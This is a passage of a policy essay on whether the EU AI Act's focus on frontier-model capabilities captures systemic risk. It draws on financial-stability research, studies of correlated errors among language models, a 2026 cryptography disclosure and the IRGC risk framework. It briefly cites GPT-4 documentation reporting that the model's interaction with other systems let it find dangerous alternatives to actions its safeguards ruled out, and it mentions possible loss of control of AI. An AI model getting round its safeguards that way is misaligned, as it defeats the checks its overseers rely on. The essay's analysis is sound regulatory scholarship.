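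The model contains no data, so it cannot show how likely such a crisis is. It also cannot represent someone who uses AI to build a weapon, because in this game harm requires many people to act. Researchers could estimate p and μ from records of how quickly human and AI traders leave falling markets. If only the most advanced AI models had a large advantage, the lawmakers' focus on capabilities would seem much better justified.

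### What financial experts expect

In December 2025, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board published a wider survey of the financial system, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) sort the sources of systemic risk into five categories and examine how AI could affect each.

| Source of risk | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
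|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Institutions owe money at short notice but hold assets that are slow to sell | Users discover a flaw in a model and rush to abandon the positions it recommended |
| Common exposure | Many institutions face the same danger | Similar models lead them to take similar positions |
| Interconnectedness | Trouble at one institution passes to others | A few AI providers become hubs on which many institutions depend |
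| Lack of substitutes | Very few suppliers offer a vital service | High costs keep out new providers and make it hard to switch |
| Leverage | Debt magnifies booms and busts | Similar and rapid reactions push prices further in the same direction |

The committee matched these sources with eleven existing features of AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems contributes to all five sources. The small number of providers and the similarity of models each contribute to four. Two further features are only potential. People might lose control of a self-aware AI, or come to rely on AI so completely that they could no longer do the work themselves.

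Cecchetti and colleagues stress that the sources of risk they identify come from choices about how to deploy AI and are not inherent to it. One of their examples involves no advanced AI. In July 2024 (they give the year as 2025), the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, and someone had to repair each one by hand. The damage was this widespread because so many organisations had installed the same ordinary software.

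The committee is less worried about speed than Danielsson and Uthemann are. Automated trading has already caused several "flash crashes", but prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. The committee worries that AI could extend such rapid reactions to parts of the financial system that still move slowly.

The list is informed judgement, and the committee itself calls it speculative and incomplete. It records whether a feature of AI could act on a source of risk but not how strongly, so a feature linked to two sources may be more dangerous than one linked to four. More fundamentally, the list cannot show that connections matter more than capabilities. Cecchetti and colleagues take systemic risk in finance to arise from spillovers, the effects of one party's actions on others, so every danger they listed had to work through some connection.

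Experts with a broader remit partly share this concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models support applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one can reach all of these sectors at once. A register of which institutions use which models would make it possible to test whether large-scale harm comes from a model's capabilities or its connections. If banks with the newest models had worse failures than banks that depended just as heavily on older ones, that would support the capabilities account. If the severity of failures depended little on the model's age and much on how many banks shared it, that would support the older concept.

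### A review that began with the Act

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* draws on a whole literature, but it is now mainly a record of what academics were worried about before the Act's duties applied. Its reviewers tested their search in May 2024 and finished the paper that November. They found 1,781 documents in three databases, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three people screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112, of which 86 passed a closer check. Those 86 supplied the taxonomy's 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

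The review cannot test the Act's definition of systemic risk because it started from that definition. The reviewers took some of their search terms from the Act's use of "systemic risk" and from the examples in Recital 110, then used the same definition and examples to organise what they found. Any risk that was large enough could enter the list. No document could count against the definition, since the reviewers never asked whether "systemic" was the right name for a large risk. They also didn't apply the whole definition, as their selection shows no sign of the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

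Both sides of the dispute can find support among the 50 sources of systemic risk. The list includes model capabilities, such as the ability to enhance pathogens or to persuade. It also includes reliance on a few providers, "algorithmic monoculture" (the dominance of a few similar models) and failures that cascade through networks. The list is alphabetical and unweighted, and the reviewers state that they did not judge whether any source was plausible. Even a count of how often each source came up would measure academic attention, which may have little to do with danger.

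Reviewers could do better by starting with documented harms of every size. For each harm, they would record how advanced the model was and how many organisations relied on it before checking which of the two was more closely associated with the largest losses.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In the invented case B, 300 tools failed together because they shared one model. Using different models would have protected the hospitals, banks and courts only if those models failed on different occasions. Hacker and colleagues' second level of risk, at which several models fail together, assumes that different models often fail on the same occasions. Researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly.

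*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

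Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interviews. This shows how similar the models' rankings are, but it doesn't show that the rankings are wrong, because 20 firms with perfect and identical judgement would also turn away the same three-quarters of applicants.

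The main objection to such results is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each fail 5 per cent of the easy questions and 35 per cent of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model fails 20 per cent overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both will fail on 4 per cent of questions. They actually both fail on 6.25 per cent, about one and a half times as many, even though they have no flaw in common.

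Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this kind of correction to the two sets of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the correction can hide real similarity, because researchers have to infer which questions are hard from the models' own failures. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the correction will remove the agreement it causes. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem. When they corrected for difficulty using OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost unrelated, but the similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies.

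Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, partly answer the objection with newer models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

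n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

The three judges thus provided about as much evidence as one and a half independent judges. Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for difficulty across these three models and three versions of Google's Gemini. The average correlation barely changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. However, they measured difficulty by the failures of much weaker models, and the same things may not be hard for stronger ones.

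Studies with other designs found smaller or less uniform effects. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted for some wrong answers being especially likely to be chosen. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the most agreement possible), shared errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. In 66 per cent of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Letting five programs vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures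 would have allowed.

Using the same model repeatedly is still worse than using several similar ones. When Nogueira and colleagues took all five programs from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), another forecasting test, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from separate research on other questions.

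The studies disagree about whether better models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that they do, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Even if errors become more correlated, they also become rarer. By a rough calculation from Hossain and colleagues' averages, two of the weaker judges, with 66 per cent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20, would both be wrong on about 16 per cent of pairs. Two of the strongest would both be wrong on about 5 per cent, even though their errors are more correlated. Whether that makes society safer depends on how much less people check the models' output as the models improve, which none of these experiments measured.

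The argument over difficulty also matters less for safety than for research. If three hospitals use three different models and all three models miss the same rare disease, the patients suffer equally whether the models share a flaw or the disease is hard to recognise. The reason does matter for prevention, since buying a fourth model helps with shared flaws but not with hard cases.

The experiments make it fairly likely that switching to another company's model gives less protection than the number of companies suggests. They cannot show that harm follows, because a wrong answer on a benchmark disrupts nothing and no experiment traced an error from one organisation to the next, as the cascade model does. Evidence that shared errors keep growing with capability, after a convincing correction for difficulty, would support both sides, because it would make capability a cause of correlated failure.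 If the correlation were just as high among cheap, older models that thousands of firms still use, a threshold for the most advanced models would not address much of the problem.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

An event in December 2026 combined a frontier capability with a widely shared dependency, cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks, hospitals, phone networks and governments rely on it, often on the same few algorithms.

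On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". They do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

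The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The discoveries they announced are a danger, but so far only alarm has spread from one sector to another. On 2 December, three US agencies said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that one of the three, the National Security Agency, separately called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information on the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Investors could not tell which systems were weak because nobody had named the algorithms, much as depositors in a bank run cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones.

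Supporters of the Act's approach have good grounds to cite this case. The flaws and the world's dependence on the algorithms already existed, but in 2026 models became able to find the flaws. Two companies did so separately, which suggests that the discovery came from a general level of ability and not from one lucky experiment. The danger also falls under cyber offence, one of the four risks that the Code of Practice specifies in advance.

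Risk scholars can cite this example in support of their view just as easily. The possible harm is large because so many sectors share the same component. If the models had found an equally deep flaw in an unused algorithm, few people besides mathematicians would have cared. An organisation that has already replaced the weak algorithms is safe from these flaws, however capable an attacker's model is.

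The case also fits one part of Article 3(65) badly, because the harm would not need to spread along the model's value chain. A bank could lose its customers' data through weaknesses in its own encryption without ever having bought a product built on the model. The risk would still be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the article requires, if older models could not have found the weaknesses.

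It is futile to ask which side is right about the cause. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of rediscovering the method within a year and could then break into 2,000 organisations that still use a weak algorithm. The expected number of victims is 100. Halving the attacker's chance reduces it to 50, and so does moving half the organisations to a safe algorithm. The expected number is the attacker's chance multiplied by the number of vulnerable organisations, so neither factor accounts for a particular share of the 100.

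The two factors differ in how long a remedy lasts. The companies can delay an attacker by withholding their methods, but they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Replacing an algorithm removes the weakness for good, but it takes years and every organisation that uses the algorithm has to act.

Further evidence could change this assessment. Researchers could give weaker models the same tools and computing time and see whether they find the same flaws. If only the newest models succeeded, the Act's focus on the frontier would explain why the danger appeared when it did. If models well below the frontier also succeeded, that focus would be too narrow. Outsiders cannot yet run this test because they know neither the algorithms nor the methods. If an attack happened, investigators could check whether the losses depended mainly on how capable the attacker's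 model was or, as the older concept predicts, on the number and position of the organisations still using the old algorithms.

One dramatic case is also a poor sample. The companies found these weaknesses, chose what to disclose and had strong reasons to treat the matter as important. If a mediocre model gave the same bad advice in a thousand offices, each office might record an ordinary mistake, and nobody would connect them. Disclosed incidents will therefore tend to overstate the role of the most advanced models until someone also collects the small failures and records which model was involved in each.

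## Whether one provider can manage a systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act makes each provider responsible for the systemic risks of its own model. The IRGC doubts that any single organisation can manage such a risk, because it sees responsibility as divided among so many parties that none has the legitimacy to intervene in the whole system. A provider can test and correct its model, for example, but it cannot make a hospital keep a second supplier or stop ten banks from depending on the same software.

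The Act's approach could still work if some other body oversaw the connections that providers do not control. Banking has authorities that do this. The EU's arrangements for AI models are newer and deal mostly with one provider at a time.

### Why nobody acts on the whole

Incentives are a problem as well as lack of authority, because protection against a shared risk costs money and much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose ten banks rely on the same AI model, and each could buy a back-up from a different supplier for €1 million. Each back-up lowers the banks' combined expected losses by €3 million, shared equally among them. A bank that buys one therefore spends €1 million to save itself €300,000. If all ten bought one, they would spend €10 million and save €30 million, but each bank would be better off if only the other nine did so.

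The IRGC describes a similar conflict in South-East Asia, where commercial shrimp farmers cleared mangrove forests that had protected the coast. The farmers kept the income, while everyone who lived nearby became more exposed to cyclones and tsunamis. In the 2004 tsunami, places that still had their mangroves suffered less.

The claim about legitimacy is too strong as a general rule, and the IRGC's own examples include an exception. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments, advised by industry, agreed to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments can act on a whole system if they agree on the danger, but responsibility stays divided if they don't. It also helps if only a few companies make the harmful product.

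### The IRGC's seven steps

The IRGC published a general framework for handling risk in 2005. *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (IRGC, 2017) summarises the revised version, which has five linked phases. In the first four, an organisation frames the problem, gathers evidence, judges whether the risk is tolerable, and chooses and carries out a response. The fifth, communication, accompanies all the others.

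The seven steps of 2018 build on that framework, with more emphasis on how the surrounding system is changing. Suppose a hospital uses scan-reading software that depends on a single AI model.

In step 1, the hospital explores the system around it and decides where that system ends. The IRGC calls such boundaries necessary but artificial, and warns that where an organisation draws them affects which risks it notices. A hospital that looks only at its own wards sees the model as one supplier's product among many, but if it includes the neighbouring hospitals that would take its patients in an emergency, it may discover that they all use the same model.

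Step 2 is to write scenarios that explore how trouble might spread. These should include improbable events, because the aim is not to calculate likelihood. The IRGC compares them to stress tests of how a bank would cope with a financial shock. The hospital could ask what would happen if the model were unavailable for a week during a flu epidemic. In step 3, the hospital's board sets short- and long-term goals and decides how much risk to tolerate.

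Step 4 is to develop strategies with others in the system, which includes choosing among four kinds of intervention. Prevention makes a harmful shift less likely but can backfire, as when higher dykes encourage people to build on land that floods. Mitigation works best when the cause of a harm is easy to identify and interacts little with other risks. The IRGC considers mitigation "rarely suitable" for complex systemic risks.

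The other two kinds involve accepting that the system will change. Adaptation keeps vital functions going through gradual adjustments, as when farmers change their practices to suit a drier climate. It makes sense when prevention is impossible or too expensive, or when life after the shift would not be very different. Transformation changes how the system works and moves it into a new, preferably better state. The IRGC's example is Germany's move to renewable energy. The hospital could adapt by training its staff to manage without the software for a few days. A transformation might involve all the hospitals in the region, which could spread their use across several models and agree to lend one another staff.

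When to act depends on what is driving the change. The IRGC estimates that a smaller catch can avert a fishery's collapse in less than ten years if the threat is overfishing. If the threat is shoreline building, restoration takes about forty years to have the same effect, so the authorities have to start long before the fish disappear.

Step 5 deals with unforeseen obstacles and sudden shocks. An organisation already in a crisis can start here. In step 6, the organisation chooses a strategy, tests it on a small scale if possible, and carries it out. The IRGC prefers a strategy that works tolerably well in many possible futures to one that is ideal in only one. Step 7 is to monitor the results and revise the strategy, with the date of the next review fixed in advance.

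A "navigator" co-ordinates all this. The IRGC took the name from ships, where the navigator plots the course and warns of hazards but the captain is in command. The navigator brings the parties together, decides which steps to repeat or skip, and persuades people within the organisation to take ownership of the risk.

### Article 55 beside the seven steps

Article 55 gives a provider four duties:

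- *Model evaluation.* The provider must test the model with up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.
- *Risk assessment and mitigation.* It must assess and reduce systemic risks that come from the development, sale or use of the model.
- *Incident reporting.* It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
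- *Cybersecurity.* It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Palumbo points out that the AI Act lets the provider decide which identified risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. The Digital Services Act gives very large platforms the same discretion, but it also requires outside audits, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not require.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into a more detailed process, which resembles the IRGC's in several respects.

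| IRGC step | Closest duty in Article 55 or the Code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore the system | Consider the software and surroundings in which others may use the model | Partial, because the analysis starts from the model |
| 2. Develop scenarios | Write scenarios for each systemic risk identified | Close |
| 3. Set goals and tolerable risk | Set criteria for an acceptable level of risk | Close |
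| 4. Develop strategies with others | Add safeguards to the model and restrict access to it | The provider's own share only |
| 5. Deal with obstacles and shocks | Report serious incidents and consider corrective measures | Partial |
| 6. Decide, test and implement | Evaluate the model and put the safeguards in place | Close, for the model |
| 7. Monitor, review and adapt | Monitor the model after release and update the assessment | Close, for the model |
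| Navigator | Assign responsibilities within the company | None across organisations |

The match is close wherever a company can do the work alone. It is weakest at step 4, where the IRGC expects organisations to change the system together. If a provider finds that all the hospitals in a region depend on its model, it has no duty to help them find alternatives, and it has a reason not to because it earns money from their dependence.

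Some of the provider's duties have no equivalent among the seven steps. The IRGC does not ask organisations to report incidents to a public authority, and no step specifically covers protecting a product from theft.

The IRGC's guidelines are also voluntary and address individual organisations. A navigator employed by one hospital can invite neighbouring hospitals to a meeting but cannot make them change supplier. The IRGC identifies a lack of authority over the whole system, but its proposed process gives nobody that authority.

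The guidelines offer little evidence that the process works. The Montreal Protocol preceded them by three decades, so it did not test them. The IRGC also says that the United States improved its plans for disruptions to critical infrastructure after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and that the new plans were "fully effective" when Hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck in 2017. That claim is hard to defend, because Irma cut off power to about two-thirds of Florida's electricity customers, though the plans may have shortened the blackout.

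### Supervising a bank and supervising the banking system

The IRGC left purely financial risks out of its guidelines, but banking has an authority with power over every member of the system, which the navigator lacks. Microprudential supervisors check whether each bank has enough capital to absorb its losses. Macroprudential authorities look for dangers in the financial system as a whole, including ones that would not appear in any single bank's accounts.

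The counter-cyclical capital buffer, the Basel III rule that ties banks' capital to the ratio of credit to national income, shows the difference. Under the Basel Committee's guide, the buffer is zero until the ratio is 2 percentage points above its long-term trend. It then rises in a straight line and reaches 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, with risky ones counted more heavily) at 10 points above trend. For a gap between 2 and 10 points, the formula is

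buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent. A bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion in capital, even if its own lending had not changed. National authorities use the guide as a starting point and can set a different rate.

The buffer is most useful when the authority releases it. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in loans, all counted in full, and must normally hold capital equal to 8 per cent of them. If it has exactly €8 billion and loses €2 billion on bad loans, its remaining €6 billion can support only €75 billion of lending. It has to find new capital or cut its remaining €98 billion of loans by €23 billion. If every bank does the same, healthy firms lose their credit and default, which causes further losses.

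Now suppose the authority had set the buffer at 2.5 per cent during the boom, so the bank had €10.5 billion. After the same loss it has €8.5 billion. If the requirement stays at 10.5 per cent, the bank is still short and under pressure to lend less. If the authority releases the buffer, €8.5 billion is enough for €106 billion of loans, so the bank does not need to cut lending. An official responsible only for this bank might prefer the higher requirement, since more capital makes the bank safer, but one responsible for the system has to consider what happens when all the banks cut lending at once. The Bank of England reduced the British buffer from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020 for this reason.

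A comparable rule for AI would increase providers' duties for widely used models as hospitals, banks and courts came to depend on them, even if the models had not changed. The AI Act has no such rule. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold to keep up with technology, but not to account for society's dependence on it.

### Does the Act stop at the level of firms?

Keller and colleagues describe two dimensions of systemic risk in finance. The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is distributed at a given moment, through links between institutions and shared dangers. The time dimension is how risk builds over years, as firms take too many chances in a boom and too few in a slump.

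They argue that AI can worsen both. Financial firms buy many of their AI services from a small number of technology companies, but authorities have mostly reserved the label "systemically important" for banks, insurers and market infrastructure. Supervisors also lack full data on which firms depend on which suppliers. A model's decisions can produce the data used to update it, so that an early error reinforces itself. Most AI systems in finance had also never been used during a crisis, and firms may put off retraining them because of the cost.

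The Commission's 2021 proposal did little to address systemic risk. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its purpose and on the harm it could do to people's health, safety or rights. Officials could consider how many people it might harm, but Keller and colleagues object that harm to many people is not the same as losses that spread from one victim to the next. The proposal covered credit-scoring programs because they might discriminate, but it did not address the risk that many lenders using similar programs would all stop lending at the same time.

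Keller and colleagues reject two defences of this omission: that existing financial law might already cover the danger, and that the danger might be too small to justify more rules. They argue that the existing rules on automated trading address only part of the problem and that the financial crisis showed how much stability matters. They concede, however, that the AI Act may have been the wrong law for the purpose.

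Hacker and colleagues cite Keller and colleagues' paper and Cornelia Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* for the view that the Act's concepts of risk stay at a "micro or meso-level", roughly that of firms and groups of firms, and do not reach the whole system. The two papers support this less directly than the citation suggests. Keller and colleagues covered developments only until February 2023, before negotiators had added the category of models with systemic risk, so they did not assess Article 55.

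Kutterer discussed that category a month after the political deal of December 2023, but her main complaints were that the definitions were circular and that there was no agreed method for measuring systemic risk in technology. One of her examples fits the view better than those complaints do. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 listed many risks, most of which researchers had already found in smaller models. One of the new risks was the model's interaction with other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards ruled out.

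Article 55 itself is better evidence, because every duty in it concerns a provider's own model. A provider could perform all of these duties well without learning that its customers also depend on a competitor's model with the same flaw.

### Who could see the whole

The AI Office comes closest to supervising the whole field. It deals with every provider of a model with systemic risk, so it could notice that two companies had reported similar failures. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. These powers apply only to models and their providers, so the AI Office cannot require a hospital, for example, to keep a back-up.

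The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and the AI Office's first requests for information that month went to individual providers. The answers could help the AI Office compare companies, but it is unclear whether it has used them to map which sectors depend on which models.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Kutterer lists other planned tasks, including helping with evaluation methods and monitoring safety risks. In June 2025, the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places on the panel. It is unclear whether the panel had issued any alerts by December 2026.

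The Act requires an alert to concern a particular model, so the experts would have difficulty using one to warn that most of Europe's hospitals relied on three similar models, none of them dangerous by itself.

Incident reports could reveal more, because they describe harm that has already happened. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, for example, to a death, serious damage to health or property, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code gives a provider two days after learning that its model was involved to make a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death.

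But a provider often depends on its customers to tell it what went wrong, and small errors spread across many offices may never produce a serious incident. The provider in case B would not have to report at all, because its model is outside the category. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish the reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many it has received or whether they show a pattern.

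Responsibility is divided further when a model is built into a large platform. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have left advance investigations of these combinations to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. They favour a joint assessment of how the model changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which dangers arise only from the two together. For the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, the assessment would cover both how often the model makes errors and how search spreads them.

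### Control at the source

Supporters of the Act can reply that controlling a risk at its source is cheaper than controlling it at every connection. Suppose 4,000 firms use a model with a dangerous flaw that the provider can correct for €5 million. If each firm had to spend €20,000 to find the flaw and work around it, the total would be €80 million, and some firms would miss it. Kutterer similarly says that the rules target a small number of companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models. The Montreal Protocol also worked at the source, by limiting production of ozone-depleting chemicals instead of regulating every refrigerator.

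This reply is convincing for dangers that come from what a model can do. If a model can help people make a weapon, a safeguard in the model protects everyone at once, while a hospital or bank could do little about the danger. Such a risk also meets the IRGC's conditions for mitigation fairly well, because its cause is easy to identify.

The reply does not work for dependence. Even a model with no flaws can go offline, and 4,000 firms would then have to stop work at the same time. Corrections from a single source can also cause a correlated failure, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. Keller and colleagues add that uniform legal requirements may lead developers to build similar products with similar safety mechanisms, which would make simultaneous failures more likely.

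Safer models may also encourage firms to depend on them more, much as higher dykes encourage people to build behind them. If better testing halves the chance that a model fails in a given year, but three times as many firms then use it without a back-up, the expected number of firms in trouble rises by half. Nobody has shown that firms react this strongly, but a provider that looks only at its own model would record an improvement whether or not they did.

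Managing dependence therefore requires measures that go beyond the provider. For finance, Cecchetti and colleagues propose combining competition policy, consumer protection and changes to regulation and supervision. Financial supervisors already have some of the information they need. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which supervisors use to identify the suppliers whose loss would harm the sector most. However, the registers cover only finance, and an entry for a software company may not show whose AI model its product uses.
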